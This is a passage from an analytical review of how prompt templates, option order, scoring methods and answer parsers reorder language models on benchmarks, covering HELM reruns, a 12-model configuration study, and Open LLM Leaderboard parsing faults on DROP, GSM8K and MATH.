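| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.8 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | +4.9 |
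| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.4 | +12.6 |

The order of the averages is the same under all five methods, but Aali and colleagues report that the order changes on five of the seven individual benchmarks when each model gets its best prompt. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3 Mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet 77.1% to 76.3% with HELM's prompt and trailed it 78.4% to 80.6% with the best prompts. The 95% intervals extend about 3 points on either side of each score, so neither lead is convincing.

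The change is much bigger on MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations. There, o3 Mini went from leading Claude by 13 points to trailing by 0.6, a reversal better described as a clear lead becoming a tie. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4o went from trailing Gemini 2.0 Flash by 2.9 points, which is within the noise, to leading by 6.5, which is more than noise would explain.

Taking each model's best result from five noisy scores tends to overstate its performance, especially for models whose scores vary more. Asking for reasoning also changes how the model works on the question, as well as the wording of the prompt. The comparison between HELM's prompt and the new layout is closer to a pure test of formatting.

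On the published scores, the new layout alone reverses 12 of the 105 model pairs (15 on each benchmark), spread over five benchmarks. Adding the request for reasoning gives 10 reversals compared with HELM's prompt, so the layout change reordered the models about as much. If we treat the models as independent, the lead is larger than the noise both before and after the change in only two of the 12 reversals. Both are on GSM8K, where Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 84.0% to 77.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 4B each gained a few points and passed it.

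MTEB is a public leaderboard for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Many of these models also take a short instruction describing the task, and MTEB lets submitters write their own, so prompts can already be chosen model by model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six such models on 11 datasets with about 40 instructions for each, then simulated how different choices would affect the ranking.

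In the milder simulation, one model used its best instructions while its rivals kept their defaults, which moved bge-large from fifth place to third. A developer could do the same without bad intent by reporting the instruction that worked best during development. In the adversarial simulation, one model used its best instructions and all its rivals used their worst. Any of the six models could then come first, including bge-small, which was last under the defaults. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen present this as an upper bound, since nobody who submits a model to MTEB controls the instructions for the others. All six models have at most 0.6 billion parameters, so larger ones may react differently.

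### How much of this is a scoring artefact?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring and not from the models. They tested seven models on the same benchmarks under 12 prompt templates and scored the results in two ways. The conventional method used likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions and rule-based checking of the text for most others. In the alternative method, the models wrote their answers freely and another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer matched the correct one.

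There is a plausible mechanism behind their claim. One of the templates asks the model to reply with "I have chosen option" and then its choice. A model that follows this starts with "I", so likelihood scoring compares the four letters at a point where the model would write none of them. Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90% under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points with the judge, which can't be right, because 12 scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5.)

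They measured the stability of the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which has the same range as tau. These are averages over all pairs of templates:

| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The fair comparison is between the first two columns, which cover the same models. The instability nearly disappears on ARC-Challenge, but much of it remains on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The average correlation there is below 0.6, which is the correlation when four models are ranked with first and second swapped and third and fourth swapped. The figures for all seven models probably look better because the three added commercial models are well ahead of the four small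 open ones, so few pairs across the two groups ever swap.

Human graders provide further evidence that the answers themselves change. They checked Gemma-2's replies to 50 GPQA questions under all 12 templates, and only 52% of the questions got the same verdict every time. Hua and colleagues take this as support for stability, and overall accuracy may be stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel. But they need not cancel equally for two models that are nearly tied.

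The judge isn't essential, either. On MATH, where the conventional checker simplifies mathematical expressions before comparing them, the correlation was 0.96 under both methods. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) also found that rewording the judge's own prompt can swap the positions of models in the middle of the ranking.

Replacing likelihood scoring with a judge changes two things at once, since the model now writes text and another model reads it. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) isolates one step better by changing only where the harness compares letter probabilities, either at the start of the reply or after an added line reading "ANSWER:". Six open models answered multiple-choice questions about graphs, molecules and music under five wordings. The researchers then calculated the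 range of each model pair's accuracy gap across the wordings.

For the graph questions, the median range fell from 25 points to 5, which strongly supports the artefact explanation. For molecules and music, the added line made almost no difference. A model's tendency to start its reply with another word doesn't fully explain the effect, because Gemma-3-12B already put nearly all its probability on the four letters at the start of its reply to graph questions, and its comparisons still became much steadier.

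Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found sensitivity to wording that better reading of the answer could not remove. They let the models call a program that analyses molecules. Qwen3-8B called it under four wordings of one question and answered correctly, but under the fifth it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. The median range between two models was 17 points when the models had to decide whether to call the program, and 2 points when the harness put the program's report in the prompt. Answer reading also can't explain sensitivity in embedding models, because they don't write answers.

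The artefact explanation therefore fits many of the largest swings, especially those where a harness looks for a letter in the wrong place. It doesn't cover cases where new wording leads the model to a different answer.

### Family, size and reasoning training

There is little evidence for family effects. Mizrahi and colleagues found that on LMENTRY the LLaMA-based models did about as well as the T5-based ones when each used its best instruction, but trailed on average because they scored close to zero on many paraphrases. In the embedding study, the scores of all three BGE models, which differ in size, depended heavily on the instruction for some tasks. The HELM rerun includes only one model from most developers, too few to test for family effects. Of its two OpenAI models, GPT-4o gained 4.9 points and o3 Mini gained 2.3.

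Larger models aren't reliably less sensitive to prompt changes. Su and colleagues found that changing the separator shifted Llama-3.1-70B's score on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, by 40 points and the 8B version's by 29. The smallest model in the HELM rerun, Qwen3 4B, gained the most from better prompts, but it also had the lowest starting score and so the most room to improve.

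Training a model to reason before it answers is the most promising explanation for the smaller gains. In the HELM rerun, o3 Mini was the only model trained this way. Adding a request for step-by-step reasoning to the new layout raised the other five models' scores by 4 to 10 points and lowered o3 Mini's by half a point, presumably because it reasons without being asked. But the new layout alone had raised o3 Mini's GPQA score from 57.6% to 66.6%, so formatting still affected it.

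Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares three reasoning models under prompts that differ in wording, answer format and the position of the question. The standard deviation between prompts was at most 0.8 points for Nemotron 3 Nano and for a Qwen3 model, and between 1.1 and 1.9 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. These figures are small, but Nvidia developed one of the three models, and the comparison includes only models with reasoning training. A standard deviation of 1.9 points is still enough to reorder models that are a point or two apart.

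## Twelve models ranked under 26 configurations

Parupudi varied the prompt template, the order of the answer options and the scoring method on one fixed set of questions. This was a researcher's rerun, not a public leaderboard. It covered 12 models with downloadable weights, all instruction-tuned (trained to follow a user's requests). Four are Qwen, four are Gemma and three are Llama. The only Mistral model is mixtral-8x7b, because two others hung while loading.

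Every model answered the same 3,679 four-option questions. ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU supplied 1,000 each, and the other 679 came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The prompts contained no solved examples. The software always picked the most probable token, so random token choice can't explain any difference between configurations.

| Template | Option labels | Last line of the prompt | Scoring | Configurations |
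|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | A. | "Answer with the letter only:" | Generation | 6 |
| Letters in parentheses | (A) | "The correct option is" | Generation | 6 |
| Digits | 1. | "Answer (1-4):" | Generation | 6 |
| Instruction | A) | "Your choice:" | Generation | 6 |
| Two likelihood prompts | None | "Answer:" | Likelihood | 2 |

Each generation template appears with six option orders, the original and five shuffles, which makes 24 configurations. The two likelihood prompts differ only in whether the word "Question:" comes before the question. For these, the harness scores the text of each option separately by its average log-probability per token, so the order of the options has no effect. Parupudi compares every other configuration with a reference that uses plain letters in the original order. Parupudi took all the configurations from common evaluation practice and designed none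 to cause errors.

### Who comes first

| Template | Winner | Winning score (%) | Lead over second place, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | gemma4-31b under all six orders | 87.3–88.6 | 158–206 |
| Letters in parentheses | gemma4-31b under all six | 81.5–82.5 | 187–240 |
| Digits | qwen3-14b under all six | 60.1–62.8 | 91–292 |
| Instruction | gemma4-31b under four, qwen3-14b under two | 74.2–75.4 | 7–27 |
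| Likelihood, without "Question:" | llama3.3-70b | 61.0 | 1 |
| Likelihood, with "Question:" | mixtral-8x7b | 60.5 | 3 |

Gemma4-31b therefore wins 16 configurations and qwen3-14b wins 8. If we treat the models as independent, a lead must be about 60 to 80 questions to exceed the noise. All the leads in the first three rows are larger than that, and no others are.

Mixtral-8x7b ranks 11th under the reference configuration and first under one of the likelihood prompts. Its score fell from 62.9% to 60.5%, but most of the models that had ranked above it lost far more. Llama3.3-70b dropped from 83.2% to about 60.5%, and gemma4-31b dropped from first place to ninth or tenth. Mixtral-8x7b's three-question lead over llama3.3-70b means nothing, as Parupudi says, but noise can't explain the loss of the 20-point lead that llama3.3-70b had under the reference configuration.

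Kendall's tau between the reference ranking and the other 25 averages 0.42, which means that about 19 of the 66 model pairs are reversed on average. The lowest value is −0.09, so those two rankings are practically unrelated. Some reversals are between models with nearly equal scores. The models in second to seventh place under the reference configuration score between 79.9% and 83.2%, and gemma4-12b leads qwen3-14b by only three questions. qwen3-14b is ahead under 21 of the 26 configurations, so the reference order for this pair is unusual.

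### Letters against digits

With the options in their original order, gemma4-31b leads qwen3-14b by 88.0% to 79.9% under plain letters. Under digits, qwen3-14b ranks first with 62.7%, and gemma4-31b scores at most 60.2%, the runner-up's score. Both leads are larger than the noise, and the winner changes in the same way under the other five orders.

Parupudi attributes this to the labels, but the last line of the prompt also differs. The letter template asks for "the letter only", while the digit template asks for an answer "(1-4)" without "only". The wording could matter a lot, since gemma4-31b also scores lower on some templates than others when all of them use letters. In the original order, it scores 88.0% with plain letters, 82.3% with parentheses and 75.1% with the instruction template. Qwen3-14b drops less, from 79.9% with plain letters to 74.8% with the instruction template. A cleaner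 test would use digits and end with "Answer with the number only:".

A model that starts with an explanation instead of a label could also lose points. The harness let models write at most eight tokens and looked for a separate letter or digit. If it found none, it marked the question wrong. Parupudi released counts of these unreadable answers but didn't analyse them, and proposes separating them from wrong choices in future work. Until then, the low scores under digits could reflect worse answers or answers in the wrong form.

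A token limit can reduce a score to almost zero. In the self-published book *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with 1,024. Parupudi's limit is much less severe, because answering with a letter takes one token, while a maths solution takes many. The reference scores of around 80% also show that most models usually answered within the limit under that template.

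The letter parser can make the opposite mistake. It converts the reply to capitals before it looks for A, B, C or D, so it could read the "a" in "This is a question about" as option A.

The reversal between letters and digits also doesn't look like a Gemma trait, because gemma4-12b and gemma4-31b did not shift together. Under the reference configuration, gemma4-31b leads gemma4-12b by 8 points, but under one of the digit orders gemma4-12b comes second, ahead of gemma4-31b.

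### Gemma and the change of scoring

To compare the three kinds of change, Parupudi counted the questions that a model got right under the reference configuration and still got right when only one thing varied. The middle columns below give these counts as percentages of all questions. The last column gives the share of the model's correct reference answers that were also correct under both likelihood prompts.

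| Model | Reference score | Right under all orders | Right under all templates | Right under all scoring methods | Share kept after scoring change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma4-31b | 88.0 | 80.3 | 41.2 | 21.3 | 24 |
| gemma4-26b-a4b | 82.5 | 71.8 | 31.0 | 18.6 | 23 |
| gemma4-12b | 80.0 | 67.3 | 37.3 | 17.7 | 22 |
| gemma4-e4b | 69.9 | 52.0 | 37.9 | 15.2 | 22 |
| qwen3-32b | 79.9 | 66.2 | 48.6 | 17.2 | 22 |
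| qwen3-30b-a3b | 82.2 | 71.0 | 44.9 | 48.0 | 58 |
| qwen3-14b | 79.9 | 66.2 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 59 |
| qwen3-4b | 74.7 | 60.2 | 27.1 | 40.3 | 54 |
| llama3.3-70b | 83.2 | 68.9 | 44.2 | 51.6 | 62 |
| llama3.1-8b | 64.1 | 43.4 | 39.1 | 36.3 | 57 |
| llama3.2-3b | 54.7 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 26.9 | 49 |
| mixtral-8x7b | 62.9 | 41.1 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 59 |

On average, the models answer 60% of questions correctly under every order, 40% under every template and 31% under every scoring method. Parupudi concludes that the scoring method matters most, and notes that it had the fewest variants and so the fewest chances to turn a right answer wrong. The gap between templates and scoring methods comes from the four Gemma models and qwen3-32b. For the other seven models, the averages are 40% for templates and 41% for scoring methods.

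The Gemma result is the study's best sign of a family effect. The four Gemma models all kept between 22% and 24% of their correct answers, even though they differ in size and one has a different architecture. Seven of the eight other models kept about half or more.

Much of the low figure for the exception, qwen3-32b, probably comes from its getting different questions right under the two likelihood prompts, even though they differ by a single word. It never scored below 38.0% under any of the 26 configurations. It trailed qwen3-4b under only one of them, and qwen3-4b scored at least 40.3% under both likelihood prompts, so qwen3-32b must have reached 40.3% under at least one of those prompts.

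The Gemma models' lowest scores are between 28.4% and 30.6%, close to chance. Parupudi traces the lowest of these to likelihood scoring, which probably produced the others too. The cause could be a technical mismatch between the prompt and the models. Parupudi doesn't specify, for example, whether the prompts used each model's chat template.

Verma gives an example of such a mismatch. On 1,000 MMLU questions, Qwen3-14B scored 77.2% and 75.2% by generation and 75.8% by likelihood with a plain prompt. It scored 21.1% when the harness put the question in a chat template and compared the answer letters at the first position of the reply. The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6. Verma tested one model per family and did not find the cause, so the differences may be specific to those models rather than their families. But they show that a poorly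 matched prompt can lower some models' scores far more than others' without any difference in what the models know.

### The likelihood prompts hide the options

Parupudi's appendix shows that the likelihood prompts contain the question but not the four options, which researchers call the cloze format. This changes the task because the model can no longer compare the options. A question that begins "Which of the following" loses part of its meaning, and *OLMES* (2024), a proposed evaluation standard, notes that the format can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) adds that an option can score well because its wording is common, whether or not it is a good answer.

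The size of this effect is visible in an experiment that used likelihood scoring throughout. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models. In one format the prompt listed the options and the harness compared letters, and in the other it hid the options and compared their texts. These are average scores in per cent:

| Benchmark | Options shown, letters scored | Options hidden, texts scored |
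|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |

The effect is reversed on HellaSwag because its task, continuing a text, is close to what language models learn in training. The effect on Parupudi's pooled score therefore depends on how many questions come from each benchmark.

The experiment both hides the options and changes the scored string. When Biderman and colleagues kept the options visible on MMLU and switched from scoring letters to scoring answer texts, the largest loss among their five models was 10 points. The average loss of 23.5 points here suggests that hiding the options itself lowers scores considerably, though the two studies used different models.

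Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 models of different sizes in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*. They turned each option into a statement and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, without showing it the question or the other options. Accuracy rose only slowly with model size under this method, but steeply with ordinary multiple-choice prompts. A method like this brings the scores of strong and weak models closer together, so their rankings can reverse more easily.

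In a control with 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues restored the question and the options but still used likelihood scoring. Accuracy then rose with model size about as fast as it did when models generated their answers. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.54, so individual models could still rank quite differently under the two methods.

Verma's plain-prompt result also suggests that likelihood and generation can agree when the options are visible and the prompt suits the model. Parupudi's grid has no configuration that shows the options and compares the probabilities of their letters. Adding one would help separate the effect of scoring from that of hiding the options. It would also show how much the unreadable answers matter, because likelihood scoring needs no parser. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) stresses this advantage.

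Whether a leaderboard should use the cloze format for these 12 models is debatable. Parupudi defends it by arguing that likelihood scoring is a common default. But *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in more than 100 languages, uses the cloze format only for base models, which have no instruction tuning, and uses generation for the rest.

In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) found that the cloze format tracked the progress of small base models better, while multiple choice became more competitive for larger ones. They also compared two complete set-ups, one with each format, on six small Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. Tau between the two rankings was −0.6, so 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. The set-ups also differed in how they rescaled, averaged and normalised scores, so the reversals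 can't be attributed to format alone.

### Why neighbouring models tie on stable questions

Parupudi calls a question robust for a model if the model gets it right under all 26 configurations or wrong under all 26. Any other question is fragile. Here is an invented example with three questions and two models:

| Question | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right under all 26 | Right under all 26 |
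| 2 | Wrong under all 26 | Wrong under all 26 |
| 3 | Right under 25, wrong under one likelihood prompt | Wrong under all 26 |

Under the reference configuration, P leads by two right answers to one. The models tie on Questions 1 and 2, which are robust for both. Question 3 is fragile for P, so Parupudi's method attributes P's whole lead to a fragile question, even though P did better than the other model on that question under 25 of the 26 configurations.

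The real data look much like this. Parupudi compared the 11 pairs of neighbours in the reference ranking. On the questions that were robust for both models, five pairs had identical results, four differed on a single question, and two had the same total score even though each model did better than the other on some questions. Ten of the pairs have a gap on the full set of questions, and fragile questions account for an average of 95.7% of that gap. Parupudi calls the order of these ten pairs "manufactured", meaning that it appears on the full set and disappears on the robust questions.

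But the definition itself makes a tie likely. A model can't get more questions right under every configuration than it gets right under its worst one. gemma4-31b got 30.6% of the questions right under its worst configuration, and only about 4% right under all 26. As a result, each pair of neighbours has only 72 to 336 questions that are robust for both, or 2% to 9% of the total.

Two models can differ on one of these questions only if one is always right and the other always wrong. Being always wrong is rare because the options are shuffled. Each of the four options comes first in at least one of the six orders, so even a model that always wrote "A" would get every question right at least once. Gemma4-31b got 98% of the questions right under at least one configuration.

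This also weakens Parupudi's reply to the objection that fragile questions may just be hard ones. Parupudi replies that questions failed every time count as robust. But a question on which a model guesses will usually count as fragile. Parupudi concedes that the confidence interval for nine of the pairs was bound to include zero, and relies instead on the counts of differing questions, but those counts come from the same selected questions.

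How often two models swap places is better evidence of whether their order is real. Mixtral-8x7b leads llama3.2-3b by 8.2 points under the reference configuration, and llama3.2-3b doesn't outscore it under any of the 26. Qwen3-4b beats qwen3-32b under only one configuration. Both orders count as manufactured under Parupudi's criterion, although they barely depend on the configuration. In contrast, llama3.1-8b leads mixtral-8x7b by 1.3 points under the reference configuration but loses to it under 19 others.

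Parupudi also warns against shortening a benchmark to the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones. The 100 questions that did this best were fragile for 96% of models on average, compared with 85% for all questions. On those 100 questions, an average of 5.7 different models came first under some configuration, up from four on the full set. With 100 random questions the figure was 5.1, so most of the increase comes from having fewer questions.

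### The 24 generation configurations alone

Parupudi accepts that some readers will reject likelihood scoring for chat models and drop the two configurations that use it. Mixtral-8x7b and llama3.3-70b then no longer rank first in any configuration, and the argument that scoring matters most no longer holds. Gemma4-31b still ranks first in 16 configurations and qwen3-14b in 8, including all six with digits.

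Mixtral-8x7b's first place also depended on TruthfulQA. Parupudi built each TruthfulQA question with the correct answer first, and the reference configuration kept that order. Without those 679 questions, mixtral-8x7b no longer ranks first under any configuration, though the average tau falls only from 0.42 to 0.41.

Dropping the two likelihood prompts can't raise the average tau much either. Even if both had the study's lowest value, −0.09, the average for the remaining 23 comparisons would be at most about 0.47. The prompt templates and option orders therefore reorder these models nearly as much as the full grid does.

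## Correct answers marked wrong by the answer parser

The Open LLM Leaderboard had a problem similar to the unreadable answers in Parupudi's rerun. Between 2023 and 2025, its harness marked correct answers wrong on three public tests. Hugging Face and its users worked out in some detail how this happened.

A harness can lose a correct answer at three points. The harness may stop the model before the answer is complete. The parser may fail to find the answer in the text. Or it may find the answer and fail to recognise that it equals the key, which is the correct answer stored with the question. Here is a real example of each:

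| What goes wrong | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The harness cuts the text off | DROP | The key is 12.25, and the harness stops the model at the full stop, after "12" |
| The parser can't find the answer | MATH | The model ends with a boxed 5, and the parser looks only for a set closing sentence |
| The parser doesn't see that two answers are equal | MATH | The parser treats 1/3 and 0.333333 as different |

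### DROP and the number 10

In autumn 2023 Hugging Face added three tests to the leaderboard's original four and reran more than 2,000 models (clefourrier, 2023, *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*). One of the new tests, DROP, gives the model a passage and asks a question that requires reading the passage and doing a simple operation such as counting, sorting or subtracting. The model has to write its answer.

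The announcement said that the ranking of pretrained models had hardly changed, and that this meant good models stay good on any test. But Hugging Face's blog post about the problem, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, reported that most models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP, and that only a few had DROP scores in line with their average on the four older tests. A test on which nearly every model scores very low adds about the same amount to each average, so the stable ranking was weak evidence that DROP worked.

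DROP normalises the model's text and the key, so that differences in punctuation or number format don't matter, and then compares their words. Hugging Face traced one answer through this process. The key was 10, and the model wrote "10", two line breaks, and the start of a new passage about the 2011 census. In the table, ↵ stands for a line break.

| Step | Start of the model's text | Key |
|---|---|---|
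| As written | 10↵↵Passage: | 10 |
| Split at spaces, hyphens and bars | 10↵↵Passage: (still one piece) | 10 |
| Remove punctuation | 10↵↵Passage | 10 |
| Rewrite numbers as decimals | 10↵↵Passage (not a number, so no change) | 10.0 |
| Clean up the remaining white space | 10 passage | 10.0 |

The program splits text at spaces but not at line breaks, so "10" stays attached to "Passage" and is not converted to "10.0". Later steps separate the two, but only after the number conversion has finished. The program then compares "10" with "10.0", finds no word in common, and gives the answer no credit.

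Repairing the conversion would have recovered only part of the credit, because the model kept writing after its correct answer and DROP's main measure penalises extra words. That measure is an F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the model's words that are in the key and recall R is the share of the key's words that are in the model's text. Hugging Face lists seven distinct words in the normalised text. If "10" had matched, precision would have been 1/7 and recall 1, for an F1 of 0.25 out of a possible 1.

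### Stopping at the full stop

The model went on writing because the harness cut it off only at the first full stop. The prompt held three solved examples, each with a passage, a question and an answer. A model that picked up this pattern gave its answer and then began another passage, and the harness counted everything up to the end of that passage's first sentence as the answer. A leaderboard user, binhtang, found the same behaviour in Mistral 7B, which correctly answered "10" to the first DROP question and then began a passage about a basketball team's 2006–07 season.

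The same stop signal cut off decimal answers, so if the correct answer was 12.25, the harness ended the model's text at "12". A team from Zeno, which makes software for inspecting model outputs, reviewed the results of five models with Hugging Face. They found that no model had got any decimal answer right, and that strong models that wrote long outputs had lower F1 scores.

These two faults affected rankings differently. No model got credit for decimal answers, so abler models lost more points because they would have got more of them right. Only models that continued the pattern lost points for extra text, and Hugging Face thought this was more typical of the better models. Among the five models, Falcon-180B and Mistral-7B scored lower than expected, Yi-34B and TigerBot-70B did well, and XGLM-7.5B fell in between. The sample has only one model per developer, chosen to illustrate the problem,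 so it can't show whether whole model families continued the pattern.

One leaderboard user complained that DROP had nearly destroyed the link between a model's score and its real performance. The user said Qwen-14B was vastly worse than Falcon-180B at every task they had tried, despite what the leaderboard suggested. Hugging Face confirmed that Falcon-180B's DROP score was too low, which supports part of the complaint. Qwen-14B wasn't among the five models in the investigation.

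The fault was large enough to cause such a reversal. The leaderboard's overall score was the plain average of seven tests. If, hypothetically, Falcon-180B scored 10 on DROP and a smaller model scored 50, the 40-point gap would lower Falcon's overall score by 5.7 points relative to the smaller model's. That would cancel an average lead of up to 6.7 points on the other six tests. Without both models' real DROP scores, the user's claim remains plausible but unconfirmed.

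### A trial repair, then removal

Hugging Face tried a quick fix on the stored outputs, keeping only the text before the first line break and recomputing the scores. In the census example, this leaves only "10", which the program converts to "10.0" and matches to the answer key, so one change fixes both the number conversion and the surplus text. Across models, the new DROP scores closely followed the average of the older tests.

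The agreement with the older tests was encouraging, but it is a slightly circular way to validate a test. Hugging Face had added DROP to measure something the older tests did not, so a sound DROP score could have disagreed with them. The outputs themselves are better evidence for the repair, because readers can see the right answer before the line break.

The repair couldn't recover the missing decimals because generation had stopped at the decimal point. In 10% of cases, the correct answer was a decimal and the model's output matched its beginning. Of the remaining outputs, 40% ended in a number that might have been cut off in the same way. Including the normalisation failures, Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. It also estimated that the whole autumn update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP. The launch announcement had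 said one year.

The EleutherAI harness had closely followed DROP's official scoring code, so the normalisation fault wasn't specific to the leaderboard. Hugging Face removed DROP pending a better version of the scoring, and the test did not return in the second version of the leaderboard, which opened in June 2024. After the removal, the overall average covered six tests instead of seven, so any reordering that followed came from dropping the test. The public table never showed a ranking with DROP correctly scored.

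### The colon in GSM8K

GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, joined the leaderboard in the same update. For this benchmark, the harness ended the model's text at a colon or at the word "Question". In an example from the thread *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method*, the model had to average typing speeds of 47, 52 and 57 words per minute. Its full solution correctly reached 52, but on the leaderboard the text stopped at "add the three speeds and divide by 3:", before the calculation.

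A stop signal here keeps a model from inventing the next question as it did on DROP, but "Question" was already on the list and would have done that by itself. The colon mainly cut off models that explain their working in full sentences.

ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, measured how much the colon had lowered two models' scores by removing it from the list and rerunning the test. The company that makes Smaug, one of the two models, did the rerun.

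| Model | Colon ends the text | Colon allowed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8 | 90.9 | +5.1 |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8 | 88.9 | +21.1 |

The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 18 points to 2. Both models belong to the Llama 3 line, so the colon affected models in the same family very differently. Since GSM8K was by then one of six equally weighted tests, the correction would raise Smaug's overall average by 3.5 points. Smaug could then pass a model that had led it by 3 points and never wrote colons. ArkaAbacus also found that a more flexible search for the final number gave Smaug about 2 more points on GSM8K, so the parser had been missing some answers that the harness hadn't cut off.

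Some models fared far worse and scored 0 on GSM8K. After the second version of the leaderboard opened, Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* identified a group of these models that now had decent scores on MATH. Most came from 01-ai, the Chinese company that makes the Yi models. The two tests have different questions, so the MATH scores don't show what these models should have scored on GSM8K, but they make it very unlikely that the models couldn't do school maths at all. If one of them could really solve 60% of the GSM8K problems, the zero lowered its six-test average by 10 points.

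Hugging Face knew about the colon but chose to keep it. Its staff told ArkaAbacus that they had frozen the harness so that every model would face the same set-up. They said the set-up helped a model on some tests and hurt it on others, so the overall ranking should be fair. In the typing-speed thread, they also said they lacked the computing power to rerun more than 6,000 models.

The cost was a real constraint, but the argument about balance is weaker. Although freezing the harness made the results reproducible, nothing made the gains and losses cancel for each model. For example, 01-ai's Yi-34B did well on DROP while most models scored near zero, which could offset a loss on GSM8K. Hugging Face then removed DROP, which took away that offset, and left the colon in place for about half a year.

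Replacing the old version would not have ruled out such faults either. According to EleutherAI's *Releases*, version 0.4.0 of the harness had a stop-signal bug that sometimes cut off text too early, and a later release fixed it.

### The closing sentence on MATH

The second version of the leaderboard replaced GSM8K with the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. That level has 1,324 problems in seven subjects. The prompt contained five solved examples, each ending with wording like "Final answer is 71. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face took this wording from the evaluation of Minerva, a maths model from Google. The parser looked for the same wording in the model's response and passed whatever appeared where the answer should be to SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, which compared it with the answer key.

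Many chat models solved the problem but gave the answer in a format the parser didn't recognize, so it extracted nothing and marked the answer wrong. One model wrote "So it's" followed by the fraction 1/9. Others put the result in `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a box around the final answer.

Users noticed scores that made no sense. In *Why is there a difference in the evaluation benchmarks*, diegottt compared a Qwen2.5 model's score of 0 on the leaderboard's MATH test with the 80 that Qwen's developers had reported. The leaderboard used only the hardest MATH problems, so a lower score was to be expected, but hardly a 0.

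An answer that ended with the required closing sentence could still be marked wrong. One model used the sentence exactly as required and gave the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, but the old parser extracted only the 0. The parser also failed on "100%", matrices and unions of intervals. When comparing answers, it did not treat "k = 1" as equal to "1", or recognize two forms of the same square root as equal when one contained 1/2 and the other 0.5.

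When the second version opened, Hugging Face noted that chat versions of models sometimes scored considerably lower on MATH than their base models, and suggested that some chat training impairs mathematical skill by making models too wordy. A few months later, its staff attributed such low scores to the missing sentence. Chat training may still impair mathematical skill somewhat, but those scores could not show whether it does.

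### 3,751 models rescored

According to Hugging Face, the leaderboard replaced its old checker with Hugging Face's own Math-Verify in February 2025 by changing three lines of code. Math-Verify accepts final answers in many formats, can parse sets, intervals and matrices, and compares numerical values as well as symbols. Hugging Face applied it to every model submitted since June 2024.

The average model got credit for 61 more problems, or 4.66 percentage points, but the gains were very uneven. The scores of Qwen models more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled. Nvidia's AceMath models took over the top of the MATH table, and almost all the models directly below them were Qwen derivatives. On 1,324 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the exact order within the new top 20 may be partly due to chance. The gains for the Qwen and DeepSeek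 models are much too large to be explained that way.

Hugging Face attributes the biggest subject gains, 8.27 points in algebra and 6.93 in prealgebra, to better handling of sets and matrices. That may explain the average gains, but some models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects, so the old parser must have rejected almost all their answers. Omitting the closing sentence the parser expected explains those gains better, because a model that habitually omits it would have its answers rejected on every problem.

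The top four models in the overall table kept their places. The number of Qwen-derived models in the top 20 grew, and some models rose by 200 places or more. Two hundred places is about 5% of the list, and a small gain can move a model that far where many fine-tuned copies have almost the same average. MATH was one of six tests in the average, so a model needed to gain 6 points on it to rise by 1 point overall. The 2024 change in averaging rescaled scores on multiple-choice tests but not on MATH.

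Of the public leaderboard events, this one shows the clearest link between a harness change and model families. The questions stayed the same but the rule for extracting answers changed, and the models that gained most were known to write answers in a way the old rule rejected.

### What the old score measured

A model earned a point on the old test only if it solved the problem and the parser could read the solution. Its score was therefore

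old score = share of problems solved × share of correct solutions the parser could read

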